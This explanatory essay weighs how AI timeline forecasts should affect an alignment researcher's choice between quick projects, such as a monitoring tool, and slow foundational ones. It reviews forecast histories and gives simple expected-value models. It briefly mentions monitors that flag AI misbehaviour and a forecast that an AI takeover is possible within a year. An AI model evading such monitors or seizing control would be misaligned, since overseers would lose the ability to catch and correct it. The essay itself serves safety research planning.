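# How AI timelines should affect a researcher's choice of alignment projects

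## What are AI timelines, and which research choices depend on them?

An AI timeline is a person's forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they don't. Timelines matter to an alignment researcher choosing a project because research can take years, and a result is worth much less if it comes after the systems it concerns.

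A researcher might be choosing between two projects. One is a monitoring tool, a program that reads an AI system's outputs and actions and flags anything suspicious for a person to check. A developer could deploy it next year. The other is a theory of agency, a mathematical account of what it means for a system to have goals and when those goals stay the same as the system becomes more capable. That might take a decade. If it does, and AI transforms the world in three years, the theory will arrive seven years too late. If AI takes thirty years to transform the world, engineers will have twenty years to build on the theory, but the monitoring tool will probably have gone out of use along with the systems it was written for.

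The choice looks easy once she knows the date. But nobody knows the date, and forecasters who give one often mean different events.

### The milestones

Most timelines are about transformative AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined this for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as AI that changes the world at least as much as the rise of farming or industry did. The definition is about effects on the world and leaves open what the AI can do. The bar is very high, and Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level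 9. On average, they gave a 35% chance to level 8 and a 35% chance to levels 9 and 10 combined.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do the intellectual work that people do, though definitions vary a good deal. The same survey used a strict definition, under which a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Even a very capable system would not count if a company kept it for its own use. AI could also be transformative without being AGI, for example if it were brilliant at biology and useless elsewhere, and AGI might change little for years if firms were slow to use it.

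For planning, the philosopher Toby Ord prefers a threshold based on AI's effects. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay from Forethought, he defines transformative AI as the point where, for example, AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this point because plans that mature after it are likely to be severely disrupted. He says such concepts seem clear from a distance but become vague as we get closer to them, and notes that a piece in *Nature* had already argued that existing systems count as AGI.

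Automated AI R&D is the milestone at which AI systems can do all the work of AI research and development without human researchers. Companies have already made some progress toward it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as integral parts of the research pipeline at leading developers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the remaining progress into stages. An Automated Coder could replace a developer's whole coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher would also match the best human's "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from the results, and would make human researchers obsolete. The later stages are AI that at least equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence, which far exceeds them.

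Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In the group's simulations, some takeoffs last months, while others stall until developers get more computing power. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after the Automated Coder, and a 60% chance that it would arrive less than three years after.

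The same person can expect these milestones years apart. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) forecasts when AI will reach "parity", the point at which dismissing every human in a field would be better than going back to the AI of 2020. The median forecast is early 2031 for parity in AI research, and late 2034 for parity in everything needed to sustain and improve AI and to win wars, including mines and factories. A tool for monitoring AI systems that do AI research has to be ready by the earlier date, but a plan for governing automated factories may not be needed until later.

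It is harder to say how much longer, because subtracting one median from another can exaggerate the wait. Suppose a first milestone takes 2 years with probability 60% and 20 years with probability 40%, and a second follows it after 1 year (60%) or 10 years (40%), independently. The median wait is 2 years for the first milestone and 1 year between the two. But the chance that both steps go quickly is only 36%, so the median total wait for the second milestone is 12 years. Subtracting the medians therefore gives a gap of 10 years, although the median gap is 1 year. Redwood Research makes the same correction to its own figures. Its medians for research parity and for AI at the level of top experts are about 3.5 years apart, but its median time from one to the other is about 1.75 years, provided that research parity comes before 2035.

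Wording can matter even more. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. A researcher who relies on someone else's date should keep the definition it was given for, and be somewhat skeptical of both.

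### What a median leaves out

A timeline is a probability distribution over dates. Its median is the date by which the person gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading proponent of short timelines. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to equal top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some year after 2050, so "four years" is a poor summary of his timeline.

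Most such curves have a hump in the near future and a long tail. At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project gave Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder as a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The 90% date is more than fifty years after the 50% date, which is five years after the 10% date.

When choosing projects, it is useful to read the curve as a survival probability, S(*t*), the chance that transformative AI has not arrived *t* years from now. Two researchers can have the same median of ten years but very different curves. Suppose one is fairly sure of the ten-year estimate, with S(5) at 95% and S(30) at 2%, while the other is very unsure, with S(5) at 70% and S(30) at 25%. A five-year project has a 5% chance of coming too late by the first researcher's forecast and a 30% chance by the second's. The second researcher also has far more reason to care about worlds in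 which transformative AI is still decades away.

People also treat different summary figures as if they were comparable. When the group behind *AI 2027* published a new model in late 2025, several newspapers compared the group's earlier most likely year with the new model's output at median settings and reported a large delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) points out that this comparison is invalid. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a smaller change than the headlines implied.

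The conditions attached to a forecast are also easy to miss. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Someone who held those views, and gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2065 under the same assumption, would have an unconditional median in the later 2050s. AI Futures Project stated in its mid-2026 update that its dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. A researcher who expects governments to slow AI progress would need to add that delay to the dates.

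The models do not narrow the range much either. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model because changing one parameter could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each doubling in the length of task that AI can complete is easier than the last.

### Payoff time and its parts

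The researcher has to compare the forecast with each project's payoff time, which is the time from starting the project until its results can change how people build, test or govern AI systems. Payoff time is easy to underestimate because finishing the work is only one step. Ord allows about five years for a book, which covers planning it, getting a contract, writing it, waiting for the publisher, and then waiting another year or more for it to have an effect.

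An alignment project has four such parts. The figures below for the two example projects are invented, but their proportions are meant to be realistic.

| Part of payoff time | Monitoring tool | Theory of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the area | 1 month | 18 months |
| Doing the research | 6 months | 5 years |
| Being believed | 2 months | 2 years |
| Being adopted | 3 months | 18 months |
| Total | 1 year | 10 years |

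The last two rows cover testing and adoption, which usually get too little attention. A researcher can test a monitoring tool by planting known misbehaviour in a set of records and counting how much of it the tool catches, so a sceptic can find out how well it works in an afternoon. No comparable test exists for a theory about systems that nobody has built yet, and critics can dispute its assumptions for years. Engineers can add a monitor to a running product if it is cheap and does not raise too many false alarms, but somebody has to turn a theory into a method before they can use it.

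Commenters on Nesov (2025), *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, disagreed about who controls adoption. One argued that if the leaders of an AI company do not respect a line of research, their AI systems are unlikely to pursue it, so researchers should put credibility first. Another replied that near-frontier models are on public sale and outsiders can use them. A third objected that the companies hold most of the computing power and may keep it for themselves. The second is right about research that needs little computation, such as most theory, for as long as the best models stay on sale. Public access helps less with the final step, because only a developer can change how it trains its own systems.

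AI assistance will shorten some of these parts more than others. In experiments from early 2026 that Redwood Research describes, AI systems carried out fairly straightforward safety research that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Their main obstacle was poor judgement. This kind of assistance speeds up the work in the second row of the table, for the monitoring tool before the theory, but it helps much less with getting others to believe the results.

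### Research areas by payoff time

Near-term research produces results that current AI developers could use within about one to three years. Foundational research is work on basic theory or understanding whose practical use is many years away, if it ever comes. Four areas cover much of this range, and the estimates given here of when each becomes useful are rough.

Evaluations test what an AI system can do and how it behaves, including whether it misbehaves when it has the chance. They produce useful results in months to a year or so. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers them first in its chapter on risk assessment.

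Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided, such as having one system criticise another's answer. Developers could build a successful method into training within one to three years.

Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network to explain why it produces its outputs. A tool that detects one kind of internal signal might take a year or two to build, while a full account of how a large model works could take ten years or more.

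Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what goal-directed systems are and how they should reason and decide. It is likely to take at least a decade to produce useful results, and Nesov concedes that it may have no hope of practical use for decades if humans have to finish it. He thinks it is still worth doing because AI systems might continue the unfinished research.

These labels are only a starting point, because how soon research pays off depends more on the project than on the field, as the interpretability example shows. Two people with the same job title can therefore have very different deadlines.

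### Three decisions

A timeline can affect what a researcher works on, when she does it, and how long she trains first. Discussions of timelines tend to treat these as a single choice, although each involves different considerations.

The choice of what to work on, here between the monitoring tool and the theory, depends on the chance of finishing in time and on leverage, which is how much good a piece of work does if a particular timeline turns out to be correct. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives examples in both directions: detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are worth most if time is short, and building an AI safety community in China is worth more if time is long.

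A researcher who has chosen a project still has to decide when to start it. She could build a monitoring tool now, for example, or wait until AI systems can write most of the code. A commenter on Nesov's essay recommends waiting on projects that are heavy in engineering. Ord's argument favors starting now, since he expects the field to be less neglected later, which makes direct work count for more today. Waiting can also leave too little time for slow projects. If transformative AI is ten years away, a ten-year theory project started in year eight would finish too late.

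Training delays every project that comes after it. If she first does a five-year doctorate, she would finish the one-year monitoring tool in six years and the ten-year theory in perhaps fourteen, since the doctorate would teach her some of what she needs for the theory. The training may improve every project for the rest of her career, if she has enough time to use it before transformative AI arrives.

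A change in forecast need not affect all three decisions. For example, a researcher with no talent for mathematics will not write the theory of agency on any timeline, but if her forecast drops from thirty years to three, she should still think hard about whether to start the doctorate.

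## How have expected arrival dates moved since 2022?

Between 2022 and late 2026, most forecasters moved their expected dates for advanced AI much earlier, but not steadily. Some of those who publish most often moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

### Forecasts made before 2025

The best-known early forecast comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when a developer could afford it. Her median arrival date was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to 2040, partly because she had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, which was a lower bar than she had used before.

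AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asked mostly identical questions in 2022 and fourteen months later, in October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between. The median expected date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Some of the change may come from who answered, because the second survey drew respondents from six leading conferences and journals, up from two.

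Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, fell further. In 2020 the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in about fifty years, and by December 2024 it was 2031. The Metaculus question is a poor guide for planning research because its definition of AGI requires robotic skills but not the ability to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas.

| Forecast made | Who | Milestone | Median | Other points on the curve |
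|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | about 2050 | 15% by 2036 |
| Mid-2022 | 738 AI researchers | Machines better at every task | 2060 | – |
| August 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 2040 | 35% by 2036 |
| October 2022 | Superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | after 2050 | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, 75% by 2100 |
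| October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Machines better at every task | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| December 2024 | Metaculus users | AGI, including robotics | 2031 | 25% by 2027 |

### Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2021 to 2026

AI Futures Project has published a dated record of median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, made by Kokotajlo and Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*. AGI here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A year alone in the table means the middle of that year. Both men said their medians had moved a year and a half earlier, and the last row subtracts that amount.

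| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| First half of 2022 to July | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

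Lifland has given his reasons for most of these changes. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought AI safety attracted people who were biased towards them. In 2022 language models did far better than he had predicted on MATH and MMLU, which test competition mathematics and general academic knowledge. He thinks GPT-4 probably contributed to the next change. He has forgotten exactly why he changed his forecast in mid-2024, but believes it was at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. If other forecasters are influenced by their peers in the same way, agreement among people who work together is weaker evidence than it looks.

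Late 2024 also brought reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI progress had sped up that year, and forecasters had to guess whether the faster trend would last. Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he often put his early 2025 forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

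In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the dates in *AI 2027* were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that this median had moved to 2028 by the time the story came out in April 2025. The team considered setting the story a year later, but decided that this would take a lot of work and hardly change its implications. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

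Both men then lengthened their timelines. Kokotajlo had moved to 2028 because of an argument, developed partly by Lifland, about the gaps between scoring well on benchmarks and doing a programmer's job. He suspected that slowing gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, had made him receptive to it. Lifland added two years in July 2025, after correcting errors in the group's timelines model and after a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. He added two more in November because of early results from a new model.

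A long online critique of the model behind *AI 2027* had helped bring the errors to light. One objection concerned the assumption that each doubling in the length of task AI can complete might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 6 months, all the doublings together take 6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 60 months. Task length therefore becomes infinite after five years whether AI starts at one-minute or one-day tasks, so the measured starting point makes little difference to the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and paid the critic $500, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) acknowledged a further weakness: nobody knows what task length would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length would.

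### The shorter forecasts of 2026

Forecasts reversed direction again in April 2026 and moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his nearly two years earlier, to mid-2030. Much of the change came from measurements of the length of software tasks AI could complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated in March 2025 that this length was doubling about every seven months. Kokotajlo now put the doubling time at four months and Lifland at four and a half.

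Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to cut his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

The length of task that AI can manage depends heavily on the kind of task. A Redwood Research post estimated that AI could manage tasks about 20 times longer than those in METR's test set if checking the results was easy and took few resources. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the manageable length was a half to a third of that on METR's set.

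By August, AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time and would be 20 for an Automated Coder, and that uplift minus one was doubling every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys would give a much earlier date, because reported uplift there rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months and at that rate would reach 20 less than six months later. Kokotajlo thought staff probably overestimated their uplift, and he gave weight to colleagues who believed the growth was slower. The group's timelines became slightly shorter in that update, and its members felt somewhat more confident in them.

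Three months later they revised them sharply. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the current acceleration.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that all its contributors now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. In July, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of AI R&D was the end of 2028 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The update also calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4%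 chance of so large a speedup by November.

The group's simple extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Its full model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Several of these methods use data from one company over about a year, so their agreement is not strong confirmation. The measurements behind them are also imprecise. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge how much of the acceleration came from AI.

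Cotra now works at METR, though she took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling the pace of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Models improve through extra computing power as well as better methods, so if only the methods are improving faster, they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Better methods depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because researchers use up the easy discoveries first. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

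Cotra's estimate depends a good deal on the equal weighting. If labour had two-thirds of the weight, the range before her last adjustment would be about 3 to 5. She calls her figures very uncertain, but she thinks the METR report points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

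Other people changed their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remain.

### How far apart forecasters still are

The Forecasting Research Institute panel gave much later dates in April and May 2026. The median date for AGI was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. The experts' forecast implies only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, after allowing for the chance that it does not arrive this century. AI Futures Project now gives at least a 35% chance of a broadly similar milestone before 2028. The panel's definition is strict about price and public availability, and its members answered before METR's report, but neither difference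 seems large enough to explain the gap.

Redwood Research's median for parity in AI research was in between, at early 2031. Redwood's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before METR's assessment, gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

Recent results count against forecasters who expected slow progress. The panel's experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks about three and a half hours long with 80% reliability. A model reached three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics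 by about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd finds that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while experts and superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred.

These successes were mostly on benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, and forecasters could underestimate progress on all three and still be right about when AI will replace researchers. The scoring of *AI 2027* has the same problem. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and the group later raised this to 70–90%. A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario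 had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue at the leading companies had since overtaken its prediction. Revenue is evidence that customers find AI useful, but it is weaker evidence about research. METR's assessment is more relevant to the objection because METR examined research directly.

### How often a median moves

The monitoring tool in the earlier example had a payoff time of one year. Seven of Lifland's nine revisions between 2021 and April 2026 moved his median arrival date by more than that, two of them to a later date. From 2022 onwards, three of Kokotajlo's revisions moved his median by more than a year, one of them to a later date. Several smaller revisions between January 2025 and January 2026 together delayed his median by almost three and a half years.

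Some of this movement comes from forecasters rethinking their estimates, not from developments in AI. One commenter on the forum LessWrong compared his own medians with those in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), then corrected himself after thinking more carefully, and remarked that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

Medians also move later when time passes without AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in the next two years and has a median of ten years. If two years pass without AGI and she learns nothing else, she has to remove that 20%, and her new median is the date by which she originally gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving. If her distribution has a long tail, that date could be several years after her original median.

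Kokotajlo's forecasts have shifted enough to make even a three-year project hard to plan. A project started in January 2025 would have been due to end in January 2028, about six months after his median date for AGI at the time. A year later, his median was almost three years after the project's end date. By November 2026, he and his colleagues put the chance of AGI arriving before the project ended at 35–65%.

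## How much must a forecast move before a different project becomes best?

Some forecasters have moved their median timelines by several years within a single year, but a researcher usually shouldn't change projects each time this happens. In the example below, the same one of two projects remains better as the median falls from thirty years to four, and the other becomes better when it falls to three.

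### A simple model

Suppose that a project keeps its full value if it pays off before transformative AI arrives, and is worth nothing otherwise. Then:

expected value = *v* × S(*t*)

Here *t* is the project's payoff time, S(*t*) is the survival probability at that date, and *v* is the project's value if it finishes in time. The value *v* accounts for the chance that the research fails, so a theory with a 10% chance of working that would be worth 40 if it worked has a *v* of 4.

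The easiest way to get S(*t*) from a median is to assume that, until AI arrives, its chance of arriving is the same every year. The survival probability then halves every *m* years, where *m* is the median, so S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*m*). With a median of five years, S(*t*) is 50% after five years and 25% after ten.

Project A, which resembles the monitoring tool, is worth 1 and becomes useful after one year. Project B, which is foundational research, is worth 4 and becomes useful after eight years. These numbers are illustrative.

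| Median (years) | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.98 | 3.32 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 3.03 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The break-even median is the one at which the two projects have equal expected value. B takes seven years longer than A, so waiting for it costs 7/*m* extra halvings. B is worth four times as much, which makes up for two halvings. The projects are therefore equal when 7/*m* = 2, or *m* = 3.5 years. For any two projects:

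break-even median = difference in payoff times ÷ log₂(ratio of values)

Delays raise the break-even median. If B takes ten years instead of eight, the figure is 4.5 years.

A researcher whose median is near the break-even median loses little value by choosing the wrong project. If she chooses B, she gives up about a fifth of the value she could have had with a median of three years, and nearly all of it with a median of one year.

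If a researcher had used Kokotajlo's median date for AGI as her deadline since the end of 2024, it would at first have been about two and a half years away, favouring A. In January 2026 it would have been almost five years away, favouring B, and in April a little over three years away, favouring A again. If she had started B in January, going back to A in April would have raised her expected value by only about 8%, and the time it takes to settle into a new project could easily have cancelled that gain.

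By the autumn, A was clearly the better choice for anyone who shared Kokotajlo's views. According to Lifland and colleagues, his August forecast gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. That forecast already put A well ahead, so the group's move to 2027 in November only widened its lead. With a median of one year, B would have to be worth 128 times as much as A to break even. Transformative AI may come some time after the Superhuman AI Researcher, which would help B a little. Someone who agreed with the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose median for AGI was 2050, would still prefer B by more than three to one.

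Payoff time also shrinks as the work gets done. A researcher four years into B has four years left, so B now takes three years longer than A instead of seven. Her break-even median is 1.5 years. A forecast that should stop a newcomer from starting B may therefore not be a reason for her to abandon it.

### The guess about value

The value ratio of 4 was a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The break-even median is 7 years if B is worth only twice as much as A, and 1.75 years if B is worth sixteen times as much. Two researchers who both have a median of 5 years can therefore choose different projects if one thinks the theory has a 10% chance of working and the other thinks 5%.

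Suppose a researcher thinks B is worth four times as much as A but could be wrong by a factor of three either way. Her break-even median could then be from about 2 to 17 years, which covers most of the range of forecasts in the last section.

People do seem to be wrong by that much. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022), six effective altruism researchers each spent an hour or two comparing the value of 15 documents, which ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. They ranked the documents fairly similarly but disagreed greatly about how much more valuable one was than another. One researcher's estimates spanned about 5 orders of magnitude, and another's spanned more than 12.

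The participants also contradicted themselves. When one compared documents in steps, his answers implied that one document was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the same two directly, he said 33 times. Two alignment projects are much more alike than a forum comment and Shannon's paper, so errors in comparing them should be smaller. But the participants were judging finished work, which should be easier than judging a proposal.

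Sempere then studied something closer to a choice between alignment projects. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), researchers valued a set of grants by two methods. The two 90% ranges a person gave for the same grant often did not overlap, and many participants put most of the value on a single grant. After an hour's discussion their estimates mostly agreed. Sempere treats this as weak evidence that the estimates had become more accurate, since social pressure could also have produced agreement. A researcher close to her break-even median might still learn more from arguing with colleagues about B's value than from reading another forecast.

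In his essay for Forethought, Ord applies the same reasoning to his own work. He estimates about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within the five years he allows for writing a book, so a book keeps about 80% of the value he would otherwise have given it. He used to think there was no time to write another book, but now believes he overestimated the strength of that argument.

He also guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after accounting for timelines. His own median is 2038, so on his forecast even a ten-year project keeps more than half its value and only has to be about twice as good as a quick alternative to remain the better choice. He thinks people's best options are often several times better than their second best. The guess would be wrong for someone whose options were closer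 in value, or whose median was 2029.

### Why the median is not enough

The shape of a forecast can also change the choice. Suppose B is now worth 2.5, and two researchers both have a median forecast of five years. The first thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in any year. For her, A is worth 0.87 and B is worth 0.82, so A is the better choice by a small margin.

The second thinks that current methods will either succeed within about five years or run into difficulties that take decades to solve. Her survival probabilities are 90% after one year, 50% after five and 45% after eight. For her, A is worth 0.90 and B 1.13, so she should choose B.

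To choose between the projects, each researcher needs only S(t), the chance that AI has not arrived by time t, at each project's payoff date, rather than a median. B is better if the ratio of its value to A's is greater than S(1)/S(8), which is 2.6 for the first researcher and 2 for the second.

Published forecasts look more like the second researcher's. Given the median of Lifland's late-2025 forecast for the Automated Coder, a constant yearly chance of arrival would imply a 90% chance by 2047, but his forecast doesn't reach 90% until 2085. The constant-chance formula therefore undervalues very slow projects for anyone whose forecast has a long tail.

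*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) gives an example in which two options tie if transformative AI arrives on the median date, the end of 2033. Someone could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy that would make her 40% more effective in every later year. She would have seven years of work without the degree, or five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness, which is also worth seven. With a distribution of dates instead of the median alone, getting the degree is slightly better, but it is worse if work before 2029 counts for several times as much as later work.

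### Ord and Cotton-Barratt on early and late work

So far we have assumed that each project's value is the same whenever a researcher does it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argues that timing can change the value of work by a factor of ten or more. The essay covers all threats that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, with AI as its main example.

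Ord's reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what will help. Someone could spend ten years on the safety of self-improving AI and then find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. By waiting, they could have chosen better. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

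Other kinds of work are worth more if they come early. Correcting a field's direction saves more effort the sooner it happens, and a skill learned early is useful for longer. An hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord thought early work on direction or growth could plausibly be worth ten times as much. He also accepted that some research has to happen in sequence, which is a reason to start early, but he was least sure about this. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

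He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on setting direction, improving their abilities and building the field, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He made exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was real, make the subject academically respectable, or help attract money and people.

This advice depended on the forecasts of the day. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI by 2040 and the median leading AI researcher expected it by 2050, so he assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He was right that the details were hard to foresee, since nobody had yet invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But both parts of the argument weaken as the date gets closer. A researcher who expects transformative AI in three years can study systems that may closely resemble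 it. A field that kept growing by 20% a year would be about 240 times larger after thirty years, but only 1.7 times larger after three.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted most of Ord's points but objected that nobody knows when a risk will arrive. AI might come early, and only people who are already working can prepare for that case, while many others will have time to prepare for a late arrival.

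He compared two problems: making AI safe if it arrives within 20 years, and making it safe if it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He left out the possibility that it takes longer. He also assumed that nobody has much idea how hard either problem is, so each doubling of total effort raises the chance of success by about the same amount. The value of an extra year of work is then inversely proportional to the total work done by the deadline. If the later problem eventually gets ten times as much work as the earlier one, each extra year on it does a tenth as much good.

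His first model multiplies three ratios:

value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on late AI = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (ratio of total work, late to early)

Relevance measures how well work done today will fit the problem when it arrives, which is Ord's nearsightedness. The second model allows for growth by assuming that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase in the total effort on a problem today keeps the total 1% higher from then on. Under his assumption about returns, a 1% increase is worth the same however large the total has become, so the date doesn't affect the result. The result depends only on the ratio of probabilities multiplied by the ratio of work already done. Colleagues at the institute supplied the estimates.

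| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work by the deadline, late to early | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work already done, late to early | 3 | 1–10 |

With the median estimates, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work aimed at early AI is about three times as valuable as work aimed at late AI. The second gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at late AI is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two. He concluded that both kinds of work were worth doing, that work on late AI should mostly try to attract more people, and that the field was perhaps neglecting early AI.

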